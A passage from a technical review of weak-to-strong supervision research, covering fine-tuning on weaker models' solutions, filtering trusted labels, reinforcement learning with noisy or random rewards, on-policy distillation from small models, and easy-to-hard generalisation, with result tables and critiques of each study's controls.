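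In the experiments with larger students, some supervisors were smaller than their students but scored higher on MATH before the students were fine-tuned. A 7B supervisor scored 77.8%, while its 14B student started at 62.2%. A 32B student rose from 60.4% to 83.6% after training on unfiltered solutions from a 14B supervisor that scored 80.6%. The student finished only three points above its supervisor, so most of its 23-point gain could have come from catching up.

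### What made a supervisor useful

The researchers compared supervisors trained with and without reinforcement learning. Without it, increasing the supervisor's size from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference to the 7B student. The 32B model without reinforcement learning scored 60.4% on MATH and the 1.5B model with it scored 59.0%, but the student reached 67.2% after training on the 32B model's solutions and 71.2% after training on the 1.5B model's.

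On AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, the 32B model scored 42.5% and the 1.5B model scored 27.5%. The 32B model's student still did worse than the 1.5B model's student, scoring 40.0% against 52.5%. The students differ by only five problems, but the direction matches the MATH result.

Size mattered somewhat more among the supervisors trained with reinforcement learning, up to a point. For the 32B student, replacing a 1.5B supervisor with a 7B one improved the MATH result by 11.4%, but moving from 7B to 32B added only 0.4%. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* concludes that a supervisor's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. The paper treats supervisors as having reasoning ability if they had been through reinforcement learning, but that training may have changed how they wrote as much as what they could solve.

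In another experiment, the student trained only on solutions with wrong final answers. With the 1.5B supervisor, the 7B student's MATH score rose from 60.2% to 70.2%. Its average over five tests rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 45.6% when it trained on all solutions and 50.8% when it trained on correct ones. The larger students also improved with wrong-answer solutions alone.

A solution can be mostly right and still end in a wrong answer. In one published example, the problem reduces to finding the last digit of 2<sup>10</sup> + 3<sup>10</sup> + … + 11<sup>10</sup>. The supervisor set up this sum correctly but took 5<sup>10</sup> to end in 0 rather than 5, so its final answer was 0 instead of 5. Before training, the student misunderstood how to count the possibilities in the problem. After training, it set up the sum correctly and got the right answer. A student could learn useful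 steps from solutions like the supervisor's, but the supervisor's error here was a slip on a problem within its abilities.

### Predicting which answers are correct

In *Trust Functions*, a network uses the activations at the last token the supervisor writes to predict whether the supervisor's answer is right. In mathematics, this lets it use information from the whole solution. The student never copies that solution, and instead trains by reinforcement learning with the supervisor's chosen final answers as the answer key. On multiple-choice questions and chess puzzles, the student learns to produce only the answer or the move.

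The main claim is that students trained on the most trusted labels match students trained on correct ones. These are some of the results:

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Student, unfiltered weak labels | Student, trusted weak labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
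| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The students with trusted labels did significantly better than those with correct labels in five of 21 comparisons and significantly worse in seven. The other nine showed no significant difference. The claim therefore holds in many cases but not generally, and in chess it failed badly for the larger OLMo students. The students with correct labels also trained on only as many examples as the others, at most 2,000 for multiple choice, so a student with access to all the correct labels might have done better.

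When training on trusted labels works better than training on correct ones, the choice of examples seems to explain most of the advantage. In chess, the network tends to select easier puzzles. The researchers took the puzzles it had selected for the Qwen 14B student and replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, which were slightly better labels. The student then scored 43.6%, almost as much as with the supervisor's moves and more than the 39.9% it reached after training on randomly chosen puzzles with correct answers.

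The benefit of the filter varies widely. For the Qwen students in mathematics, training on weak labels chosen without regard to reliability recovered 73% to 85% of the improvement from correct labels. The Llama student got worse when trained on such labels, but improved by more than five points with trusted ones.

The researchers also tested a chain in which each student supervises the next, larger one. They did this only in chess, starting from Qwen3 0.6B. The final student, a 14B model, scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the 0.6B model and 46.1% from an 8B model. A chain without the filter reached only 39.1%. Burns and colleagues had also found that intermediate steps helped in chess, but they saw little or no benefit on their other tasks, so it isn't clear that this result would extend to mathematics.

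### The correct labels behind the predictor

In a chess test, the researchers varied the number of correctly labelled examples the network learned from and measured how often it ranked a random correct move above a random wrong one (guessing would score 50%).

| Correctly labelled examples | Correct move ranked higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 50,000 | 96% |

A thousand examples are therefore enough to train a usable filter, but the main experiments used far more. For multiple choice, the filter network trained on about 100,000 labelled questions, while each student trained on at most 2,000 weak labels per test subject. For mathematics, the network trained on the roughly 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, and the 1.7B supervisor's students then trained on about 400. The chess chain also needed enough labelled puzzles to train networks for successive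 supervisors.

*Trust Functions* compares its students with students trained on correct answers to the target questions, which nobody would have in practice. It doesn't compare them with a student trained directly on the 100,000 labelled questions, which anyone using the method would have, so it doesn't show whether training on those questions would have been better.

The labelled examples must also resemble the target task. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions scored 92% on other sets, using the same ranking measure, but a network trained on chess scored 56% on multiple-choice questions, which is little better than guessing.

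Within mathematics, the network was much less reliable on hard problems. The researchers trained it on MATH and used it to choose answers to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. It chose 416 of the 1.7B supervisor's answers, 345 of them to problems in the two lowest difficulty bands, which make up only a quarter of the set. About 80% of its choices in the lowest band were correct, but only about ten of its 51 choices in the two highest bands were. A filter like this can find the supervisor's correct answers to easy problems, but it gives little reliable supervision on the problems the supervisor finds hardest.

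### A habit of reasoning or an ability to reason

Suppose a small model has learned through reinforcement learning to work step by step, check its work and state a final answer clearly. A larger model is better at mathematics but often answers too quickly, or in a form that the grading program can't read. Training the larger model on the small model's solutions could teach it the small model's habits and so let it outperform its supervisor, even if the solutions taught it no mathematics.

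Several results in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* fit this explanation. Training on solutions with wrong final answers raised scores by 10 points, compared with 18.8 for correct solutions. The students also wrote much longer responses after training. On AMC, the 14B student's average response grew from 644 tokens to 1,559, more than the 1,003 it averaged after reinforcement learning.

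On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the 7B student scored 14.1% before training. Guessing would average 25%, so the student was probably often failing to give a valid answer. After training only on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, it scored 35.9%. Some of that improvement must come from giving valid answers more often. The problem is clearest on GPQA, but it could also have lowered the student's starting scores on the other tests.

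Habit can't easily explain all the results, though, because the content of the solutions evidently mattered. The 7B student solved 44 more MATH problems after training on correct solutions than after training on wrong ones. The 0.5B supervisor had also been through reinforcement learning, yet its unfiltered solutions made the student worse. However, filtering for correct answers may also improve the style, because a solution that runs on until it hits the token limit, or never gives an answer, counts as wrong.

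A good control would be to train the student on its own solutions, written in response to a good prompt and filtered in the same way. If it improved just as much, it didn't need the supervisor's reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* comes closest to this, though the supervisor still supplied the examples in the prompt and helped to choose the questions. The researchers fine-tuned students on either model's solutions to the questions on which the two models agreed, and the student's own solutions generally worked better than the supervisor's. They suggest that more accurate steps and the format of the solutions may both be responsible.

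In preliminary tests, the same researchers found that prompting with examples brought out most of what Llama 3 70B could do on GSM8K and MATH, and that fine-tuning added little or made performance worse. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports large gains for the same model on the same datasets, but its supervisors were chat models trained to give clear answers, while its students had only been pretrained. Without knowing the students' accuracy under a good prompt, we can't tell whether the gains came from better formatting or better reasoning.

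The Llama result in *Trust Functions* is the best evidence against the habit explanation. The student had already learned to follow instructions, and it trained on its own attempts, so it couldn't pick up the supervisor's style by imitation. Training with trusted labels raised its score from 45.8% to 51.1%, while training with randomly chosen weak labels lowered it to 43.0%. Practice alone should have helped in both cases, so the improvement came from correct information in the labels. However, about 95% of the trusted labels were correct, and the network that selected them had learned from correct answers to GSM8K. The result is good evidence that a student can learn from a weak model's reliable answers, but the selection limited those answers almost entirely to problems the weak model had solved.

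The chess results are less useful for this purpose. The untrained students scored 0% because they usually failed to write a valid move, so some of their gains came from learning the format. The supervisors needed 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles to overcome the same problem.

### Problems the supervisor could not solve

None of these experiments groups the test problems by how often the supervisor solves them over many attempts, so none can show that a student solves problems beyond its supervisor's abilities. The 1.5B Qwen supervisor scored 59% on MATH and its student scored 79%, so the student must have solved at least 100 of the 205 problems its supervisor got wrong. But each model had only one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the supervisor may have been able to solve many of those 205 problems, and so may the student before training.

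*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* separates its MATH results by the dataset's difficulty levels. The supervisor, Llama 2 7B, solved only 7% of the easiest problems, while its student solved more than 30% of them after training. On the two hardest levels, students that had been through preference training did better than the ceiling model, which had only been fine-tuned on correct solutions. The difference could therefore come from the extra stage of training rather than from weak supervision. The levels also reflect how hard people find the problems, so they don't mark the limits of the supervisor, which failed on most of the easiest ones too.

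In *Trust Functions*, the supervisor, Qwen3 1.7B, averaged 4.3% on AIME, while its 8B student rose from 18.9% to 26.6%. The student therefore improved on problems that its supervisor seldom solved, after training on answers to mostly much easier ones. Training on weak labels chosen without the filter raised its score nearly as much, to 26.0%. *Trust Functions* also includes a Llama experiment, because Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards carry no useful information. However, the supervisor already scored 43.5% on the test used in that experiment, so the result doesn't show whether a model that benefits less from uninformative rewards would make similar gains on AIME.

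## Reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a weak supervisor doesn't have to show the student how to reason, but it may reward wrong solutions. Researchers have studied such errors mainly by corrupting the rewards on purpose, and have found that some models improve even when the rewards carry no information.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The student writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight, and each gets a reward, normally 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

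$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes a solution's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct solutions get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

If the answer key contains a wrong answer that three of the six incorrect solutions reached, that answer is an active noisy label. Those three solutions get +1.3, and the other five, including both correct ones, get −0.8.

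A weak model that judges solutions might instead accept one of the two correct solutions and one of the six wrong ones, and training would then push the student towards both equally. *Rate or Fate?* showed that random errors like this mostly just slow training down if the judge favours correct solutions overall.

Training that only penalises rejected solutions still makes wrongly accepted ones more likely, because the probability taken from rejected solutions has to go to the others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares GRPO with one variant that only reinforces accepted solutions and another that only penalises rejected ones. All three reached similar accuracy on science problems, as theory predicts.

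### Few problems, wrong answers and self-made rewards

The same paper has the broadest set of tests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B to 7B parameters, including Qwen2.5-Math models, which had been pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. They also trained Llama 3 models with 3B and 8B parameters that could already follow instructions. The problems came from mathematics, science and what the paper calls graph tasks, two kinds of computer-generated puzzle that are rare in pretraining text.

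In the first test, the models trained repeatedly on only eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set, before its training reward levelled off. A copy that trained on 2,048 problems was two points behind at the same stage. Eight problems can't contain much mathematics, so most of this gain was probably elicitation. The 3B Llama model gained 10.8 points, and Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

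The second test used 2,048 problems and replaced the correct answer in some of them with the model's own most common wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most cases. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on the graph tasks.

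A weak supervisor that was wrong 70% of the time would probably do more harm than the random errors in this experiment. The researchers chose which answers to corrupt at random, so the 30% that stayed correct covered every level of difficulty. A weak supervisor's mistakes would cluster on the hardest problems and might leave hardly any correct answers there.

In the third test, the models had no answer key and made their own rewards. One method, majority voting, followed TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025). The student writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the key. If the student gets a problem right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the correct answer wins the vote and training makes it more common. But if one mistake is more common than the correct answer, training reinforces that mistake.

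The other method, self-certainty, gives a solution a higher reward the more confident the student was when writing it. It measures confidence by how far the student's probabilities for each token are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.

Rewarding self-certainty made performance collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only for the mathematics-specialised models. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. For a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so they earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that prolonged training on rewards like these could end in collapse.

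### Reward saturation and faithfulness

The researchers attribute these differences to how quickly each model's training reward stops rising. They define saturation as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and the 3B Llama model took 55. Both models did most of their useful learning before saturation. Afterwards, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about two points.

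Training reward that saturates quickly is a bad sign because a model can earn full reward by memorising the answers to its training problems. The models that saturated quickly when trained on correct answers also tended to do worse when trained on corrupted ones. Llama learned wrong answers in mathematics almost as fast as correct ones, so someone watching only its training reward would not have noticed the difference.

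When GPT-4o grouped the solutions by approach, Llama's were more varied than Qwen's throughout training. This is evidence against the possible explanation that Llama's solutions were too alike, leaving it little to explore.

Llama's reasoning in mathematics was often unfaithful, meaning that many of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them. This is consistent with memorisation. A language model judged faithfulness by checking whether each solution's reasoning contained what it needed to justify the final answer and was consistent with it. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of two other models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

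The evidence for this explanation is weaker outside mathematics. In science, all the models' reasoning was highly faithful, and on the graph tasks Qwen2.5-Math and Llama were about equally faithful, yet Llama generalised less well in both subjects. The researchers therefore combined their two measures by counting variety only among faithful solutions. The combined measure identifies the best model in all three subjects, but they adopted it after each simpler measure had failed in at least one subject, and they estimated variety from only eight problems per dataset.

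The researchers identify failure by a saturated reward with no improvement on other tests. A supervisor without correct answers could measure the reward and treat saturation as a warning, but couldn't score the other tests to confirm the failure.

### Reliable training before unreliable rewards

If unfaithful reasoning causes the failure, teaching a model to reason properly beforehand should prevent it. The researchers tested this in mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B. They first pretrained some copies further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Finally, they trained each model by reinforcement learning with one of three weak signals.

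| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority voting | 70% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Final solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra pretraining, final solutions only | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

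Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation, as the explanation predicts. The traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the final solutions, but both contained far fewer than the extra pretraining data. The extra pretraining helped little without the traces.

Llama could learn from unreliable rewards after training on tens of thousands of traces, all with final answers the researchers had checked as correct. A weak supervisor couldn't provide such traces for problems it can't solve. It might be able to provide them for easier problems, but the experiment doesn't test whether those would be enough.

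The study provides only limited evidence about learning from a weaker model, because no weaker model acted as supervisor at any point. The wrong answers and the rewards based on voting and confidence all came from the student itself.

Second, the researchers used only problems that the student had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts before training, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same reward. They also left their smaller models out of the graph tasks because those models had never solved any. Even the hard science test consists of problems that the untrained models had solved once in 16 attempts. The results therefore describe how students learn from bad rewards on problems they can already sometimes solve. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts will contain a correct solution to reinforce, even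 with a perfect answer key.

### Improvement from random rewards

Qwen's tolerance of wrong answers is less impressive in the light of an earlier result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them useless as information about correctness. These were the gains on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct answers |
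|---|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| Matching the majority vote | 27.1 | 93% |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Chance | 21.4 | 74% |
| Giving an answer in the required format | 13.8 | 47% |

A Qwen student model that improves by 24 points when rewarded for wrong answers can't owe that improvement to the supervisor's knowledge. Useless rewards like this often failed with other model families, so the effect seems to depend on something Qwen acquired in pretraining.

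*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to a part of GRPO called clipping. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, for example 20%. A probability of 90% can't rise by 20% without exceeding 100%, so clipping limits only how far it can fall. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier still, which strengthens the model's existing behaviour. If that behaviour happens to be good for mathematics, accuracy rises.

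Other researchers suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination, meaning that the pretraining text included test material. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers, and locates the change in particular layers of the network. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a model that had merely learned to finish its solutions properly would also get questions right that it had previously got wrong.

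*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Its authors believe their training problems were not contaminated, since Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources include none of their datasets. This does not rule out contamination of the test problems.

The choice of prompt may explain part of the gain from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the researchers behind the original result, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt without any training, close to the 21.4 points from random rewards. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question *Spurious Rewards* and other papers. They argue that before anyone claims reinforcement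 learning improved a model's reasoning, it should at least beat prompting with worked examples or a request to reason, which needs no training.

The habits explanation and the contamination explanation could both be partly true. If either is, Qwen's gains in mathematics are poor evidence that a student has learned from its supervisor. This probably applies to the experiment with 70% wrong answers too. Clipping can't explain the gains there, because the researchers made only one update per batch of solutions, so no probability had moved far enough to trigger it. But even with a wrong answer key, a solution can earn a reward only if it finishes and gives its answer in the right format, and those habits help on every problem. When the student is a Qwen model, it is therefore especially important to include a control with uninformative rewards and to test a second family of models.

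### New ability or more frequent success

Even perfectly accurate rewards may not teach a student to solve new problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with an answer key or another automatic check. The trained models solved more problems on one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them when each had between 128 and 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

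A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate per attempt to 50% raises that chance only to nearly 100%. If the same training makes the model abandon an unusual approach that solved a second problem 1% of the time, its chance of solving that problem in 256 attempts falls from 92% to zero. Training can therefore make a model much more accurate on single attempts while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

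Pass@k with so many attempts also counts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. This probably favours the untrained model, whose answers are more varied. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training with verifiable rewards can encourage correct reasoning, not just correct answers, if the model already has the necessary foundations.

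*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also offers some evidence against Yue and colleagues. For most models and tests, training on eight problems improved results with 4, 8 and 16 attempts as well as with one. The researchers take this to mean that training was doing more than closing the gap between one attempt and many. These are the gains, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by the time its reward saturated:

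| Test | One attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 29.7 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.7 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.3 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.7 |

On the first two tests, the gain shrinks as the number of attempts grows, as Yue and colleagues would predict, though scores close to 100% would also leave little room for improvement. On AIME the gain grows, and with 16 attempts the trained model solved five more of the 30 problems. But 16 attempts are too few to show new ability. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 3%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would rise from about 2% to 39%, but the untrained model would probably have solved the problem within 1,024 attempts.

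The answer to this dispute may depend partly on the training method. *ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that penalising wrong solutions, without rewarding correct ones, improved pass@k in mathematics, perhaps because it doesn't concentrate the model on a few approaches that already work. Nobody seems to have established how much training, or what kind, would enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

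Yue and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed well ahead of the untrained model even when both were given many attempts. This training seemed to add ability, but the result is discouraging for weak supervision because the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Whether a weaker model's reasoning could have the same effect remains untested, since the fine-tuning experiments with weak supervisors didn't give the untrained student hundreds of attempts.

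### Using the change in a small model

In several methods from 2026, developers first train a small model by reinforcement learning, which takes little compute, and then compare it with its earlier version. The difference between the two becomes the training signal for a larger student. These methods are called on-policy because the student trains on text it generates itself.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, introduced the simplest version, Direct-OPD. As the student writes, the two small models calculate how likely they would have been to choose each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio:

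$$\text{reward} = \log \frac{\text{probability after the small model's training}}{\text{probability before the small model's training}}$$

If training raised a token's probability from 10% to 30%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If training lowered it from 20% to 5%, the reward is about −1.4. A separate penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point.

Direct-OPD works better than imitation when the small model has improved but still usually chooses the worse step. Suppose there are two possible next steps, A and B, and B is better. Training has raised the small model's probability of choosing B from 20% to 40%, so it still chooses A more often. The student also starts at 40% for B, so imitating the small model would not change it. Direct-OPD multiplies the student's probability for B by 2 and its probability for A by 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). With a penalty of standard strength,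 and once the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the student chooses B 64% of the time.

Feng and colleagues justify the reward with a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. When a model maximises a reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the best it can do is

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}$$

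where β is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities therefore equals the original reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each problem. In this sense, the two versions of the small model store the reward that trained it. The equation is exact only if training reached the best possible solution, and a small model may be unable to do so.

The small model in the main experiment had 1.5B parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%.

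| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

Two of the three students were already more accurate than the trained small model, but they still improved. When R1-Distill-7B was trained to imitate the small model instead, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to about 50%. Each test has only 30 problems, so the gains are only one to three problems, but every change was an improvement. A second pair of small models, trained on different data, gave similar gains.

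The reward is reliable only on text the small models can interpret. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution worked better than training on the first 6,000, perhaps because the two small models' probabilities become erratic late in a long solution that neither would have generated. A higher reward didn't always mean higher accuracy, and the best penalty strength varied between pairs of models. A developer without correct answers to check against would find it hard to know when to stop trusting the reward.

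Direct-OPD also doesn't remove the need for correct answers. The student never sees an answer key, but the small model trained with one, so the student receives reliable supervision through a weak model rather than learning from that model's own unreliable judgement. The method's main benefit is that it saves compute. Reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model, while the transfer added only four hours on fewer chips. Developers can't train the small model on problems whose answers nobody can check, but they could train it on easier problems and hope that the resulting change helps on harder ones.

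### A signal that needs no answer key

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use a similar difference to build a teacher for the student to imitate. The teacher's score for each possible next token is the original student's score plus the difference between two smaller models' scores. In one experiment, with Qwen3-8B as the student, this difference was Qwen3-4B's score after reinforcement learning minus its score before. The student's average on four mathematics tests rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, above the trained 4B model's 48.8%. In code, it rose from 57.6% to 60.9%, slightly below the trained 4B model's 61.5%.

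Another experiment comes closer to true weak supervision. Yu and colleagues used the difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, without training either model further. The idea is that whatever makes a 4B model better than a 0.6B one may also improve an 8B model. The two smaller models averaged 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics, both below the 8B student's initial 17.0%, but the student still improved to 23.0% without an answer key. In code, it gained only 1.2 points.

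These gains may still come from eliciting ability the student already had. Yu and colleagues ran the student in "non-thinking" mode, in which Qwen3 models answer without their usual long reasoning. In their tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on AIME 2024, whereas Feng and colleagues recorded 72.5% for a model of the same name, presumably with long reasoning switched on. The 8B student would probably also have scored much higher with long reasoning. If so, both experiments could have succeeded largely by getting the student to reason at greater length. A fair comparison would include the untrained student in thinking mode.

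### Combining the small model's change with an answer key

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the small model a more limited role. Their method, OPRD, trains the student with GRPO and an answer key, and uses the change in the small model only to enlarge part of each update:

$$\text{new update} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

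Here *g* is the update from the answer key, *d* is the direction in which training changed the small model, and λ is normally 0.5. If *g* is (3, 4) and *d* points along the first axis, the new update is (4.5, 4). It would be the same if *d* pointed the opposite way, at least after an initial warm-up period. The small model therefore influences which part of the update gets larger, while the answer key determines whether the student moves forwards or backwards.

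Park and colleagues compared the main methods using 4B models to help 8B students. The figures are averages over AIME 2024 and two kinds of logic puzzle:

| Training method | What the student learns from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 13.2% |
| GRPO | Answer key | 45.4% |
| Ordinary imitation | Trained small model | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning | Small model's correct solutions | 48.6% |
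| Direct-OPD | Change in the small model | 37.8% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | Change in the small model | 49.2% |
| OPRD | Answer key and change in the small model | 60.8% |

The trained small models averaged 44.0%, so students trained by Direct-OPD did worse than their supervisors. The set-up may partly explain this. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, although Feng and colleagues had found that the best settings depend on the models. The students' scores are also averages over five points during training, which favours methods that learn quickly. Still, the result suggests that the change that training makes in a small model can be a poor guide when nothing corrects it.

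OPRD can help a student far outperform its supervisor. In one logic puzzle, a small model that solved only 29% of the problems helped its student reach about 88%, more than the student achieved with GRPO alone. The small model's influence was greatest at the beginning and faded as the student improved. But the answer key determined which solutions were right, so this isn't evidence that a weak model's judgement alone would be enough. Like GRPO, OPRD can't learn from a group of solutions that all get the same reward, because the small model has no update to enlarge. This happened with most groups in an experiment where most of the student's answers were invalid.

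### Guiding a student without training it

A small model can also influence a larger one through text. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small model take turns adding to one chain of thought. Reinforcement learning updates one copy based on whether the final answer is correct, while the other stays fixed and writes that answer. A stronger model then replaces the fixed copy, with no further training.

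The results with Qwen models were mixed. Qwen3-4B solved 96.9% of the mathematics problems alone and 96.1% with a trained 1.7B partner. On logical reasoning questions, the trained partner raised its score from 81.2% to 82.8%, or two more questions out of 128. An untrained partner lowered its scores on both, so training at least reduced the harm from adding the small model.

Larger models improved more on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual pattern puzzles. For these tests, Liang and colleagues trained a different and much bigger partner, the 276-billion-parameter Inkling-Small. With its help, Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 or 5.2, depending on how long it could reason. But the paired procedure ends the reasoning at a fixed limit and prompts for an answer, whereas a model working alone must stop and answer unprompted. This difference could explain some of the improvement.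 A fairer test would also interrupt the strong model when it works alone and prompt it for an answer.

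## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

A weak supervisor could label only the problems it can solve reliably and leave the student to solve harder ones without labels. For example, a teacher who is sure about two-step word problems but not about eight-step ones could write solutions to the two-step problems alone. If training on those solutions also improves the student on eight-step problems, researchers call the effect easy-to-hard generalisation.

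This design uses only correct labels, so a student that fails on hard problems can't have learned the failure from its supervisor's mistakes. It therefore tests only how well training on easy problems generalises to hard ones. Experiments don't need a weaker model as supervisor, because correct answers to easy problems can stand in for the labels of a supervisor that is reliable on those problems.

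### Early results

Burns and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using several measures of difficulty. One was the Elo rating of chess puzzles, which depends on how well people do at solving them. Training on easy puzzles didn't help with hard ones (rated above 2000), but models trained only on puzzles rated below 900 or 1200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher.

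For the language tasks, they rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it consistently. They then varied the difficulty of the training questions while keeping the number of questions the same and all the labels correct. Accuracy on the full test generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training set, though large models trained on easy questions often did well too.

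They also used GPT-4 to label the easier question in each pair. By this measure, students generalised very well from easy questions to hard ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, and some long questions may have been easy for small models because they gave more context. A noisy measure puts some hard questions in the easy set, which makes generalisation look better than it is.

Hase and colleagues were more optimistic. They tested Llama 2 70B on four question-answering datasets, with measures of difficulty that included school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard ones. In the GSM8K test, they gave the model eight worked examples with two or three steps each, and it then wrote out solutions to problems that needed six to eleven steps.

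Easy examples helped less as the gap in difficulty between them and the test questions widened. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the improvement and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The model could not have learned college physics from ten third-grade questions, so Hase and colleagues take the result as evidence that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining.

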